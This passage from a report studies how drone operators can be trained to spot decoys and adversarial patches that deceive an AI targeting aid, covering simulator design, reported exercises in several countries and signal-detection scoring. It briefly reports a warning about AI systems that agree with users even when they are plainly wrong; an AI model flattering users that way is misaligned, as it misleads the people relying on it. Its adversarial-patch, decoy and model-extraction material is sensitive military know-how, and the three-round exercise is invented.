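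A simulator can also understate how well a deception works. The five-colour paint scheme from Yeghiazaryan and colleagues worked better in their second renderer than in the one they had used to design it. A patch's success rate in a simulator is therefore an unreliable estimate of its success rate in the field, and may be too low as well as too high.

For training, it matters even more that a simulated patch works from the same positions as a real one. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, define a patch's "operational envelope" as the set of viewpoints, distances and other conditions in which it succeeds. In seven real scenes, they compared printed patches with flat overlays pasted into photographs. The overlays' overall success rate was 93.54% consistent with that of the printed patches, but in close, oblique views the overlays could predict high success where the printed patch almost never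 worked. A printed patch looks much narrower from the side, whereas an overlay may still face the camera. Trainees who practised with overlays would learn to distrust the aid at an angle from which it is reliable.

Yuan and Zhang got 99.30% consistency by reconstructing each scene in three dimensions from photographs and attaching the patch to a surface in it. An army could do the same with photographs of its own training area. But the method is for mostly static scenes, and Yuan and Zhang tested it on everyday objects and street traffic, so its accuracy for drone video of moving vehicles is unknown.

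A classifier can also fail on simulated pictures that contain no deception. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026) cites several studies in which both the realism and the variety of simulated pictures affected how well military detectors performed after training on them. A fielded classifier that has processed only real video may do badly on rendered trees and trucks. Trainees would then have a good reason to distrust it, unrelated to the enemy. The staff can check for this by running the classifier on the scene without deceptions and comparing its errors with its record in the field. If it does much worse in the simulator, they can retrain a copy on rendered pictures, although the copy may not share all the original's weaknesses.

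### Scripting the aid's output

To play these deceptions, a script needs only the simulator's record of what each object is and where it is. Suppose the script's table gives a dummy launcher, seen in daylight from less than two kilometres, an 80% chance of being labelled "launcher", a 15% chance of getting no mark and a 5% chance of being labelled "truck". When the dummy comes into view, the script picks one of these outputs at random with these probabilities and displays it at the dummy's position.

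Researchers have long used simulated aids with planned errors. In an older study for the US Army Research Laboratory, Chen and Terrence had people work as gunner and robot operator at the same time. They gave them a simulated target-recognition aid that cued them by sight and touch and was deliberately unreliable. This showed how people coped with bad cues without the need for a learned classifier.

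Distributed Interactive Simulation, the data standard that links military simulators, has a built-in way to play a decoy. Under this standard, each simulator sends the others messages about its objects. JDBE's *DIS Data Dictionary* lists two fields for an object's type, one displayed to the object's own side and the other to everybody else. An opposing force can enter "dummy" in the first field and "launcher" in the second. Simulators that use both fields will then show the other side a launcher.

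Setting this field takes little effort, but the other simulators draw the decoy launcher from the same 3D model as a real one, with the same heat if they model heat, so the operator sees no clue that it is a decoy. Unless the designers also remove the tracks or cool the engine, the exercise will include deceptions that operators can't learn to recognise.

A script lets the staff show every trainee exactly the same errors and set the share of deceived cases, which itself affects how suspicious people become. They can also simulate sensors for which they have no good renderer. A real classifier is much harder to control, because it may not respond to the dummy that was supposed to deceive it.

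A script can produce errors that no adversary could cause. Suppose the table gives a patch an 80% chance of hiding a truck, and the program draws a new random number for each of 25 video frames a second. The chance that the box stays off for a full second is 0.8²⁵, or about 0.4%. The box would flicker, and operators would quickly learn that flickering is a sign of a patch. Drawing once for each pass over the truck would stop the flicker, but the patch might still hide the truck equally well from every side, and even from a heat camera on which the printed colours hardly show. An operator who sensibly checked that camera would find no box and conclude that checking was useless.

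A worse mistake is to change the aid's output without changing the scene. The aid then misses the truck, supposedly because of a patch, but the truck's roof is bare. Operators cannot distinguish this from an ordinary miss. They can catch more such cases only by doubting the aid more often everywhere, so the exercise can lower their criterion but cannot improve their sensitivity.

People who invent a classifier's errors by hand tend to choose errors unlike those a real classifier makes. Jansen and Colombo (2022), in *Wizard of Errors*, asked ten design students to imitate an image classifier that identified ingredients on a kitchen counter. For each ingredient, the students chose a right or wrong label and a confidence score. They mostly picked mistakes that made sense to them, such as sugar for salt, and hardly ever an unrelated label. They mislabelled coconut oil, which one student had never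 used, 85% of the time, compared with 32% for the other ingredients. They also gave correct labels higher confidence scores, although a real classifier can be just as confident when it is wrong.

All ten students had worked with machine learning and trained models before, so a technical background may not protect instructors from the same habits. The study was small and did not involve weapons, but the last habit, giving wrong labels low scores, would clearly harm deception training. Trainees could catch every decoy by reading the number beside the box, whereas an adversary's best decoys would get high scores.

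The staff can combine the two methods by running a classifier in advance on many pictures of each deception, real ones where possible, and recording its labels and scores in a table by angle, distance and camera. The script then replays these outputs during the exercise. The table is in effect Yuan and Zhang's operational envelope with labels and scores added. The staff still control what happens, and the errors still depend on something the operator can see. But this works only for the conditions they recorded, and they have to replace the table whenever the aid changes.

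### Clues that exist only in the simulator

Whichever method the staff choose, each deception should include a clue that the operator could also find in the field. It should be free of artefacts, which are accidental features of the simulation that reveal the deception. The table gives likely examples of both.

| Deception | Change in the scene | Change in the aid's output | Cue left for the operator | Artefact that could give it away |
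|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy launcher | An empty copy stands in a firing position | Marks a launcher, perhaps with a high score | No tracks, no crew, a cold engine | Every dummy shares one 3D model |
| Camouflage net | The net breaks up a vehicle's outline | No mark | Tracks that end at a hedge; warmth on the heat camera | Nets appear only over real targets |
| Radar reflector | A metal corner returns a strong echo | Marks a vehicle on the radar picture | The camera shows no vehicle there | The echo is identical from every direction |
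| Copied radio traffic | A transmitter imitates a headquarters | Marks a headquarters at the transmitter | No vehicles or people nearby | The recording restarts every few minutes |
| Printed patch | A pattern covers part of a roof | No mark from some angles | A visible vehicle without a box; a box that comes and goes | The patch stays bright in the shade |
| Heat patch | Panels look cooler than the surface around them | No mark on the heat picture | The daylight camera still gives a mark | The panels look the same by day and night |
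| Pattern added to the video | Nothing; the adversary alters the video stream | Marks disappear across the whole picture | The aid suddenly marks nothing at all | The video stutters when the pattern starts |

Artefacts matter because trainees learn whatever gets them the right answer. If all the dummies share a 3D model with a dented door, trainees will learn to look for the dent, whether or not they realise it. Their detection rate will rise without any increase in false rejections, as it should after good training, but they will have learned nothing they can use in the field.

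Pasted-on patches are especially likely to have this fault. Phute and colleagues note that a pattern added after rendering ignores light and shadow and can appear in front of things that should cover it. AI-generated pictures of military vehicles typically contain geometrical errors, according to *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025). If the designers generate pictures of dummies but photograph the real launchers, an operator can score well by counting axles. This problem may become more common as training centres adopt generative tools for building exercises, such as those described in *Generative AI Models, Agents and Tools for Multimodal Training Scenario Generation* (Dupree, Volkova and colleagues, 2025).

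The best protection against artefacts is to take dummies and real launchers from the same collection of 3D models, with the same dents and faded paint. Nets should cover some empty ground, and some harmless vehicles should carry tarpaulins that look like patches. The staff can also test for artefacts by showing people images of the dummies and real launchers cut out of their surroundings. If people can still tell real launchers from dummies meant to be perfect copies, something in the rendering is giving the dummies away.

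### What the opposing force may know, spend and change

In a simulator, the people playing the enemy often sit a few metres from the aid they are trying to deceive. If they can adjust each decoy until the aid fails, they are playing an enemy with a perfect copy of the software. Woo and Lee describe their own attack by the attacker's goal, knowledge, capability and strategy, and an exercise could use the same four headings. They assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, to measure the upper bound of its vulnerability. That assumption is sensible for testing a detector, but in training it would make the aid look worse than it is.

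An exercise order should state what the opposing force knows about the targeting aid. The force might know only that the aid uses a daylight camera, which is enough to choose between a plywood dummy and a heated one. It might also have a similar detector to practise on. With more access, it might be allowed to submit a fixed number of pictures to the aid and see the boxes it draws. It would have the software itself only in the hardest exercises.

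The opposing force also needs a budget to limit how many dummies it can place. Yeghiazaryan and colleagues offer a rough basis for prices. They rated vehicle camouflage as good, neutral or bad on production cost, difficulty of installation and difficulty of operating the vehicle. Their five-colour scheme scored +3 and their unrestricted paint −3. Printed strips on the ground around a car, from the earlier Australian experiment, scored 0, partly because they limit the car's movement. The ratings are the team's own judgement, but an exercise can use them to reflect the trade-off by charging more for the camouflage that best deceives the aid.

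*Testing Deception with a Commercial Tool Simulating Cyberspace* (Drew and Heinen, 2022) describes a wargame about attacks on a computer network in which the attacker and the defender both paid for their actions, including the defender's decoys. A network is very different from a launcher battery, but charging for actions in the same way would make an opposing force decide whether a fifth dummy is worth more than fresh tracks for the four it has.

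Finally, the opposing force must be free to change its methods between rounds, since a real enemy would. It should learn from the previous round only what a real enemy could observe, such as which dummies drew fire, and not what was on the operator's screen or said in the debrief. A new paint scheme may not be ready for a second round on the same day, because computing a vehicle's camouflage took Yeghiazaryan and colleagues three hours for each pass through the training pictures.

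Software could take over some of this adaptation. The abstract of the ITEC conference talk *From scripted to adaptive* (2026) proposes adding self-learning enemy forces to existing military simulators. A US Army project at the University of Michigan uses game theory to model an enemy team that makes long-term decisions. One of its papers is about Stackelberg games, in which one side commits first and the other responds. These games fit decoys well, because the opposing force has to set them out before the drone arrives. However, the published descriptions of both projects cover tactics and vehicle control, and do not mention attacks on a targeting aid.

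A self-learning enemy would also need supervision. A program rewarded whenever the aid fails will use any weakness it finds, including rendering errors. If the aid misses vehicles halfway inside a badly drawn hedge, the program will park them there, and the trainees will practise against a trick that cannot exist outside the simulator.

### The secret in the simulator

An exercise would be most realistic if it used the fielded classifier and its actual weaknesses, but an enemy would also learn the most from it. The logs would list which decoys deceive the classifier, at what distance and from what angle. Leaking an adversarial patch that works against the classifier would be worse than leaking the logs, since anybody who copies the file can print it. Many trainees would also see these weaknesses, and some would later serve where they might be captured.

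The simulator itself may expose the aid's model to extraction, an attack in which somebody reconstructs a model from its outputs for chosen inputs. The Forge, an Australian defence publication, includes extraction among the main attacks on machine learning. A simulator that lets its users build any scene and then shows them the aid's boxes makes extraction very convenient.

Armed forces could run the fielded model only in secure rooms for a few cleared operators, and give everyone else a substitute trained on unclassified pictures. However, a patch made for the substitute might also work against the real aid. In the 2026 study of driving detectors that found its patches still worked after printing, patches computed against two detectors also worked against others not used to design them. The substitute should at least have different training data, and the patches should stay inside the simulator.

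Training with a substitute classifier may also lead operators to expect mistakes that their own aid doesn't make and miss some that it does. A substitute is good enough for practising checks of tracks, heat and movement, because these reveal a dummy whichever classifier has marked it. To learn how far to trust a particular aid on a particular day, however, operators need its real error rates, which probably belong in a classified briefing.

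### A launcher battery over three rounds

The following exercise and its numbers are invented. Ten operators, each at a console, watch the same simulated drone flight over farmland. A substitute classifier serves as the targeting aid and marks objects with boxes. The staff ran it on the flight beforehand and replay its output, so all ten operators see the same boxes. They have 20 seconds to accept or reject each box, and can replay the last minute of the flight or open a thermal image of any object. They can also report a vehicle that the aid missed.

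The opposing force has a battery of four real launchers. It knows that the aid uses a daylight camera, and it has a similar detector but no access to the aid itself. Its budget for the whole exercise is 20 points. It buys four dummies for 3 points each and a 4-point roof patch, which it puts on the battery's supply truck, leaving 4 points. The clutter consists of lorries, harvesters and farm trailers. Dummies and real launchers use the same set of 3D models.

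Before each round, the staff check what the aid does. It marks all eight launchers, real and dummy, and misses the patched truck. It also marks one farm trailer as a launcher. Nobody caused this error on purpose, so the staff count it separately from the aid's deceived and sound results.

For each object, the log records what it really is, what the opposing force did to it, and the aid's label and score. It also records which pictures the operator opened, the decision, the time taken and the operator's reason.

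| Ten operators together | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dummies rejected | 12 of 40 | 30 of 40 | 14 of 40 |
| Real launchers rejected | 4 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| Patched truck reported | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Marked trailer rejected | 5 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

In round 1, the operators accept 28 of the 40 dummy marks. At the debrief, the staff replay the flight, showing what each object really was. They point out that the grass around the dummies is untouched, while tracks lead to every real launcher. The opposing force does not attend the debrief and knows only that most of its dummies drew fire, so it moves everything to new positions and changes nothing else.

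In round 2, the operators detect 75% of the dummies, up from 30%, and still wrongly reject 10% of the real launchers. If the exercise ended here, the staff could reasonably report that the operators had learned to recognise dummies.

But the opposing force has noticed that only ten dummy marks led to a strike. It guesses why and uses its last 4 points to drive a vehicle up to each dummy to leave tracks. It also parks two of the real launchers on a paved road, where they leave none, which uses no points. In round 3, the operators reject 35% of the dummies and 38% of the real launchers, so they can no longer tell them apart. Of the 15 false rejections, 13 are of the launchers on the road, and the usual reason in the log is "no tracks", because the operators had learned to rely on that one cue.

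The log also shows that the heat picture was still a useful cue in round 3. Operators rejected 9 of the 10 dummies and 1 of the 12 real launchers they checked with it. Without it, they rejected 5 of 30 dummies and 14 of 28 real launchers. In the debrief, staff can show a cold dummy with tracks beside a warm launcher without tracks, and let the operators work out what went wrong. Staff should interpret the difference cautiously, because the operators chose when to check and the careful ones may have done better anyway. To test whether the heat picture helps, staff can run another round in which every operator opens it for a randomly chosen half of the marks.

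The results are also less reliable than they look. All ten operators saw the same four dummies, so one badly placed dummy accounts for a quarter of the cases. Nearly half of the launcher marks were dummies, enough to make anybody suspicious. The patched truck gave only one case per operator in each round, so the change from one report to three and then two could easily be chance. The staff would need more hidden vehicles, and some flights with none, to find out whether operators are getting better at searching where the aid shows nothing.

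## What do armed forces already practise?

Armed forces have described several exercises with decoys, but in most the trainees are the people setting out the decoys. Few accounts are about operators learning to notice decoys, and fewer still mention a targeting aid. Some institutions also test targeting software on difficult or misleading images. These tests can reveal when an aid fails, but they don't give operators practice in noticing these failures.

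### China

*To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025), published on the news site Defense One, collects Chinese examples. It draws on outside analysts' readings of official media and military writings, so it reflects what the People's Liberation Army (PLA) is willing to publish about itself, and no outsider has checked the results.

The PLA's term "counter-AI warfare" covers attacks on the data, algorithms and computing power behind an enemy's AI. Attacks on data include signature manipulation, which can even involve imitating another vehicle's engine vibration.

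During a night exercise at the Zhurihe training ground in the Gobi Desert, the Blue Force fired on the Red Force's artillery and seemed to destroy one battery after another. When Blue began to move to avoid return fire, the exercise staff stopped the exercise and announced that Blue had already lost more than half of its fire units. The Red commander said he had spread decoy guns over the range, along with "professional stand-ins" that imitated the signatures of units and troops. According to Defense One, these misled both Blue's sensors and its AI-assisted targeting, and Blue revealed its guns' positions by firing.

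This is practice in deceiving an enemy's aid. The story comes from the winning commander, who doesn't say which decoys the software marked or whether any of Blue's crew doubted the marks. Human observers might have made the same mistake without software. Blue's crews may have learned something when the staff revealed the trick, but the commander describes no training for them.

A drill from August 2023 is closer to operator training. An air force drone regiment added "real and fake targets" to its exercises, so that its pilots had to tell decoys from real targets. Defense One reports no scores and mentions no targeting aid, so the pilots may have been judging the video by eye.

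State media described a drone regiment's training that same month. Global Times and Kadidal's *PLAAF developing new combat methods for UAVs* both relay a Chinese television report that its operators had to search for, identify and attack several targets in one flight over the north-western desert. Neither mentions fake targets, and the regiment may not be the same one, so these reports neither confirm nor contradict the account of the decoy drill.

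### Teaching Chinese officers to overrule the software

In April 2025, *PLA Daily* warned that commanders can become dependent on technology and amplify biases in its training data. It recommended teaching them when to trust an AI system and when to overrule it. It also advised units to add deception to simulations and to run wargames between people and machines in which operators practise spotting and rejecting bad advice.

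A later commentary added a way to assess the officers. Instructors would watch for an officer overriding a wrong algorithm, and the officer would explain why. The explanation is useful because an officer who distrusts everything would also override the algorithm. Instructors can check a specific reason, such as "the engine is cold."

As Defense One describes it, the advice covers both trusting and overruling the software, but the drills concentrate on overruling. Instructors would therefore also need to count how often trainees reject correct output. The advice is also mainly about commanders, whose software may recommend a whole plan of attack. A commander can question more in such a plan than a drone operator can in a box drawn around a truck.

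Advice in a newspaper doesn't show that units follow it. Defense One says Chinese leaders are already drilling their teams to notice when their own machines are wrong, but the 2023 drill is the only one it describes in which a unit's own operators look for deception.

The worry behind the advice dates back to at least May 2020, when 解放军报 (2020), the Chinese edition of *PLA Daily*, warned that algorithms built on large amounts of data remained vulnerable to poisoned data. It added that human supervision of military AI might weaken or even disappear. Morris, Gao and Wei (2025), in *PLA Watch #5*, a newsletter that analyses Chinese military writings, found a similar concern in a series of *PLA Daily* articles from May 2025. One article acknowledged that some officers relied too much on automated systems, which would be dangerous if those systems failed, while another, by Kang Ruizhi and Li Shengjie,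 called for ways to disrupt an enemy's algorithms.

Chinese writers often present the human commander as the remedy. According to DT Next, which relays a Hong Kong report on a *PLA Daily* article, commanders make the final decisions as a safeguard against errors the software cannot explain. But a commander who can't recognise those errors provides little protection. The South China Morning Post reports another *PLA Daily* warning about AI that agrees with its users even when they are plainly wrong. The error then comes from the user rather than from a decoy. If an operator asks such a system to confirm a suspicion, it could confidently say yes whether or not the suspicion is correct.

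A drill in September 2026 shows how an exercise can include automatic target recognition without testing whether operators question it. *一场无人机唱“主角”的演练* (2026), a report by 人民网, the website of the *People's Daily*, describes air force cadets defending a radar site with small drones. Jamming filled one team's picture with static. The team changed frequency and switched on target recognition, and the drone automatically marked the position, speed and equipment of three groups of attackers. An instructor said that the process from finding a target to assessing the strike took only tens of seconds.

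For the first time, the examiners gave substantial weight to the accuracy of the cadets' reconnaissance. The report mentions jamming but no attempt to make the drone mark the wrong thing. If the aid's marks were right, a cadet who accepted all of them without looking would have scored well, and the time pressure would have encouraged cadets to do so. The examiners could have tested the cadets' judgement by adding a few dummy vehicles.

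### Chinese work on decoys and detectors

Chinese institutions have also built training equipment for deception, some of it well before armed forces had machine-learning targeting aids. *激光引偏干扰半实物仿真训练系统* (孙, 张 and 饶, 2013) describes a simulator from China's naval engineering university for crews who operate laser decoys, which lure laser-guided weapons away from their targets. Trainees practise the whole procedure, which includes receiving the attack warning and the order to respond, setting up the equipment, luring the weapon away and packing up. They learn to produce the deception, but the simulator has no role for anyone trying to recognise it.

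More recent research is about learned classifiers. In *Adversarial Patch Attack Based Camouflage And Deception Method* (2025), Yang, Li and colleagues at China's main rocket research institute computed patches that made a classifier give a target whichever wrong label they chose. They had built the classifier themselves, so their success is weak evidence of how well the patches would work against another country's targeting aid.

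China's army artillery and air defence academy has tested detectors without trying to deceive them. In *ST1.0*, 吴, 连 and colleagues trained three types of detector on simulated drone pictures of tanks, then tested them on public photographs and on images from the war in Ukraine. Average precision fell as the test pictures came closer to real combat, and the best detector reached at most 54.5% on the photographs and 42.3% on the Ukraine images. An operator using such an aid would see it miss many tanks even when nobody had tried to deceive it, and would need to know this before attributing a miss to enemy deception.

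China may have tested deception outside any exercise, in a series of drone flights over the South China Sea. 聯合新聞網's *中共疑假藉無人機飛行 演練對台作戰*, a Taiwanese report of a Reuters investigation, says that a large Chinese military drone made at least 23 flights from August 2025 while transmitting other aircraft's registration codes. It usually appeared as a Belarusian cargo plane and once as a British Typhoon fighter. DroneXL's *China’s Wing Loong 2 Is Spoofing Transponder Signals* (2026) reports that analysts regard the flights as a live trial of deception. China's defence ministry had not answered Reuters' questions, so the purpose of the flights is uncertain.

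Sending false codes requires no knowledge of machine learning, since any software that relies on transponder codes will repeat the error. Diplomats and analysts told Reuters that the trick might not completely fool air traffic controllers or military radar, but could waste an enemy's time. At least once, the real Belarusian plane was flying at the same time under a different call sign, so an operator who saw both could have worked out that one was false.

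### Russia and Taiwan

In August 2026, Russia's government newspaper, Российская газета, described how Russian drone operators face deception in combat. Its article *Без права на ошибку* (2026) opens with a screen that shows heat signatures, the outline of an armoured vehicle and several antenna masts. The operator knows that only two of the targets are real. The others are heat sources, false emitters and a dummy made of plywood and canvas. The scene suggests that Russian operators expect deception in several kinds of signal at once. However, a state newspaper has good reason to make them look skilled at spotting it, and the article does not report how many mistakes they make.

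*淺談中共兵棋推演變革* (2026), an article in Taiwan's navy journal on how the PLA uses AI in wargames, recommends that Taiwan develop ways of interfering with Chinese AI. It also recommends that Taiwan's commanders work with AI decision aids so that they make sounder decisions under pressure.

### The United States

The US Army's best-documented recent example comes from an exercise at its multinational training centre in Germany in early 2025. The War Zone's *Inflatable Decoys Paired With Faked Radio Signals Used To Bait Artillery* relays the account of Colonel Josh Glonek, whose brigade took part. His soldiers put radio emitters beside inflatable artillery guns and hid the real guns elsewhere. The emitters sent a signal that the opposing force was known to look for. When the opposing force picked it up, it sent a drone or a scout to confirm that there were guns, and three times it fired on the decoys.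 The brigade's radars traced the shells, and its artillery answered with simulated fire.

The opposing force checked one sensor against another, as a cautious operator should, but was still deceived because the brigade had prepared false evidence for each sensor. A second sensor helps only if the enemy has not prepared for it, so operators need to know what is hard to fake as well as where else to look.

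Glonek doesn't say how often the opposing force inspected a decoy and held its fire, so nobody can calculate a detection rate from his account. He also doesn't mention any targeting aid. His own brigade had more than 150 drones and used them to direct 90% of its fire missions, which would make it an obvious target for the same kind of deception, but he doesn't describe the opposing force using decoys against it.

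At the National Training Center in California, a permanent opposing force hunts for visiting units' command posts. Its sensors pick up radio emissions, a drone confirms the location, and its artillery strikes, according to *Like Moths to a False Flame* (Dolan, 2025). Dolan, a captain who trains intelligence staff there, advises visiting units to build false command posts from broken antennas, spare tents and worn-out cables. Piping exhaust from the towing vehicle into a dummy generator can give the generator a convincing heat signature.

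He also suggests defending the false post against drones and scouts, because the enemy may take the defences as proof that the post is valuable and fire on it without confirming the target. An operator who had learned that real command posts have guards would reach the wrong conclusion through sensible reasoning.

Dolan calls these methods "unexercised", so his article is evidence of what one trainer wants units to do. He proposes deceiving human analysts. If visiting units adopted his methods, the opposing force would get the most practice at telling false posts from real ones, because it stays at the centre when the trainees go home.

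American ranges often use replicas to let crews practise finding and attacking foreign weapon systems. In November 2025, an exercise at Naval Air Station Fallon in Nevada included full-size copies of the Russian S-300 and Chinese HQ-9 air-defence systems. Defence Blog's *U.S. Marines train to detect and defeat S-300 during drills* explains that such copies reproduce a system's appearance and signals for this purpose. Defensemirror.com's *U.S. Marines Train with Chinese Fighter Jet Mock-ups* (2023) describes drone training beside copies of two Chinese fighters.

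In this kind of exercise, the replica stands in for the real weapon, and a crew that dismissed it as fake would fail. The same plywood or rubber replicas could be used for deception training if staff told crews that some launchers were decoys and gave the "real" ones tracks, heat and movement. The report from Fallon does not indicate that staff did this.

### American rules and software tests

The January 2023 version of DoD Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, covers weapons whose software points out possible targets to an operator. It requires tests to give confidence that a weapon will work as expected against adversaries who adapt and use realistic countermeasures. It also makes the armed services responsible for training operators and commanders to understand the system's limits, including those that an adversary's actions might cause.

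A decoy or an adversarial patch would fit that description. But the duty is to make operators understand the system, and a service could arguably meet it with a lecture on the aid's weak points. The directive doesn't require exercises in which an opposing force deceives the aid, or set a minimum score for operators.

Defense One cites two research programmes that address the software itself. GARD, run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, aims to make AI harder to deceive. TrojAI, an intelligence research programme, looks for backdoors, which are hidden faults planted in a model so that it fails when a chosen trigger appears. These programmes can make an aid more reliable, and trainers could use their results to choose which mistakes to include in an exercise. Operators still have to deal with any deceptions that get past the improved software.

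American military writers have also addressed the human side. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know* compares AI with the M16 rifle, which the Army gave to troops in Vietnam with little training and no cleaning kits. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, argues that armed forces should pay less attention to how reliable a model is on its own and more to how well people and software work together. C4ISRNET's *US must develop measures to counter Chinese artificial intelligence* (2025) instead calls for an American doctrine for disrupting Chinese AI.

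Defense One comes closest to proposing this training. It recommends giving American opposing forces AI-assisted reconnaissance and deception kits, and including real and fake targets in every major exercise. Visiting units would then have to look for decoys as well as set them out.

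## How can spotting deception be told apart from distrusting the aid?

If an exercise includes real and fake targets, staff can count how many fakes each operator rejects. A higher count alone is weak evidence that an operator can spot deception, because operators who distrust the aid in general also reject more fakes. Staff can separate the two with signal detection theory, which uses the share of fakes rejected and the share of real targets rejected to calculate one score for sensitivity (how well the operator tells fakes from real targets) and another for suspicion (how readily the operator rejects any target).

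### Two scores from two rates

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to people who have to notice when an AI system's output is wrong. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the general methods. For a targeting aid, the formulas are

- *d′* = *z*(detection rate) − *z*(false-rejection rate)
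- *c* = −½ [ *z*(detection rate) + *z*(false-rejection rate) ]

The theory assumes that everything an operator notices about a mark adds up to a single amount of evidence of deception. Deceived marks usually give more evidence than sound ones, but both vary, and the theory assumes that the amounts form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. The operator rejects any mark whose evidence exceeds a personal cut-off. Sensitivity, *d′*, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is the distance from the midpoint between the peaks to the cut-off. It is zero when the cut-off is at the midpoint and positive when the operator demands more evidence than that. The function *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(70%) is 0.524 and *z*(5%) is −1.645.

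Suppose an exercise contains 20 deceived marks and 180 sound ones. Before training, an operator rejects 6 of the deceived marks (30%) and 9 of the sound ones (5%). *d′* is then −0.524 + 1.645, or about 1.12, and *c* is half of 0.524 + 1.645, or about 1.08. The table compares this with two invented results after training.

| | Deceived marks rejected | Sound marks rejected | *d′* | *c* | Rejections that are right |
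|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6 of 20 | 9 of 180 | 1.12 | 1.08 | 40% |
| Trainee A | 14 of 20 | 9 of 180 | 2.17 | 0.56 | 61% |
| Trainee B | 14 of 20 | 50 of 180 | 1.11 | 0.03 | 22% |

Both trainees now catch 70% of the deceived marks, so they would look equally good in a report that gave only this figure. Trainee A has become better at recognising deception. Trainee B catches eight more deceived marks than before but also rejects 41 more real targets. B makes the right decision on 144 of the 200 marks, whereas an operator who accepted every mark would be right on 180.

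Trainee A's *c* has also fallen, even though A rejects no more sound marks than before. The deceived curve has moved away from the sound one, shifting the midpoint between them, while A's cut-off has stayed where it was. A lower *c* therefore indicates general distrust only if *d′* has not risen.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found that people who saw AI recommendations needed less evidence than people working alone to say that a theme was present in a set of words. Measuring accuracy alone would have missed this shift. In their online experiment, 290 people judged sets of 16 words. Some saw a recommendation from a simulated AI system that was right 70% of the time, some could explore the evidence without a recommendation, and some had no help. Neither accuracy nor *d′* differed reliably between the groups, but *c* was between 0.19 and 0.34 lower for people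 who saw recommendations than for people working alone.

That *c* measures readiness to report a theme, so the experiment supports this way of scoring but provides no evidence about distrust of the AI. Each person also made only ten judgements in the test phase, too few to score individuals. The meaning of *c* also varies between studies. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which models how people tell good AI advice from bad, a lower *c* means that people accept more of the AI's advice.

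### How much can twenty deceived cases show?

An operator who rejects 14 of 20 deceived marks could plausibly have a long-run detection rate anywhere from 48% to 85%. By the usual approximation, the 95% interval for trainee A's *d′* runs from about 0.5 to 1.8 before training and from about 1.5 to 2.8 after it. The gain could be as small as 0.1 or as large as 2.0. These ranges assume that each decision is independent, so they are probably too narrow if several dummies stand in the same field.

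More than three-quarters of the uncertainty in A's score comes from the 20 deceived marks. Doubling the number of deceived marks would narrow the margin from ±0.66 to ±0.51, while doubling the sound marks would narrow it only to ±0.62. Staff can pool results from many operators to judge a course, as long as the operators do not all see the same few decoys.

Perfect scores cause a different problem, because *z*(100%) is infinite. A common remedy is to replace a rate of 100% with 1 − 1/(2*N*), where *N* is the number of cases. An operator who catches 10 out of 10 decoys is then scored at 95%, and one who catches 20 out of 20 at 97.5%. The second operator gets a higher *d′* only because the test was longer, so the staff should give everybody the same number of cases.

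Mixing easy and hard deceptions can also distort the score. If half the dummies are perfect copies and the other half are crude enough to give a *d′* of 2, an operator who rejects 5% of sound marks will reject about 34% of all the dummies, for an overall *d′* of 1.24. If the operator then becomes more suspicious and rejects 28% of sound marks, the detection rate rises to 60% but the overall *d′* drops to 0.84, even though the operator's ability to spot crude dummies has not changed. The formula is misleading here because the deceived curve is no longer a single bell curve of the same width as the sound one. The staff can avoid this by scoring each kind of deception separately, or by asking operators how sure they are of each decision, which shows how the two rates change together at different cut-offs.

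### When is more suspicion correct?

A clue is useful if it appears more often with deceived marks than with sound ones. Suppose 90% of dummy launchers and 10% of real ones have a cold engine. A cold engine then has a likelihood ratio of 9, because it is nine times as common among dummies. In the exercise above, 18 of the 20 deceived marks and 18 of the 180 sound marks would show a cold engine, so an operator who rejected a mark on that basis would be right half the time. The operator would be right 90% of the time if half of all marks were deceived, and about 8% of the time if 1% were.

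Rejecting a mark is the better choice when the expected cost of accepting it is higher. This gives the best cut-off, expressed as the likelihood ratio that the evidence has to exceed:

best cut-off = (share sound ÷ share deceived) × (cost of a false rejection ÷ cost of accepting a deceived mark)

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) uses a calculation of this kind for a person and an automated module that both classify possible targets. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the best cut-off is 1 when half the marks are deceived, 9 when 10% are, and 99 when 1% are. The next table shows what an operator with trainee A's sensitivity should do in each case.

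| Share of marks deceived | Best cut-off | Deceived marks to reject | Sound marks to reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 86% | 14% |
| 10% | 9 | 53% | 2% |
| 1% | 99 | 15% | under 0.1% |

An operator who catches 86% of decoys in an exercise and 15% in the field may therefore be acting correctly in both. The staff would be wrong to treat the lower rate as lost skill or to demand the higher rate everywhere.

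However, the possible errors are rarely equally serious. Accepting a plywood dummy may waste one shell, but if the aid has labelled a civilian lorry as a launcher, accepting the mark could kill the driver. Rejecting a real launcher lets it fire again. Commanders have to decide how serious each error is, since the theory can only be used to work out what follows from that decision.

The likelihood ratio at an operator's actual cut-off is *e* raised to the power *c* × *d′*. It is 3.4 for both the operator before training and trainee A, and 1.04 for trainee B. By this measure, A is no more suspicious than before the course, while B behaves as if half the marks were deceived, when only a tenth are. If accepting a deceived mark and rejecting a sound one are equally harmful, all three are too suspicious. B's cut-off would be about right if accepting a deceived mark were nine times as harmful.

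If a false rejection scores 1 and an accepted deceived mark scores 9, the operator's mistakes total 135 before training. After training, A's total 63 and B's total 104. B's course reduced the damage without teaching B anything about deception, and an order to be more suspicious might have done the same more cheaply. A's result is better than B's whatever the relative weight of the two mistakes, because A catches as many deceived marks as B with fewer false rejections.

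### Exercises full of decoys

Trainees estimate how common deception is partly from how often they meet it in training. Exercise designers have good reason to include many decoys, since each one gives trainees practice. Research on searching images suggests that frequent encounters can also change how much evidence people demand.

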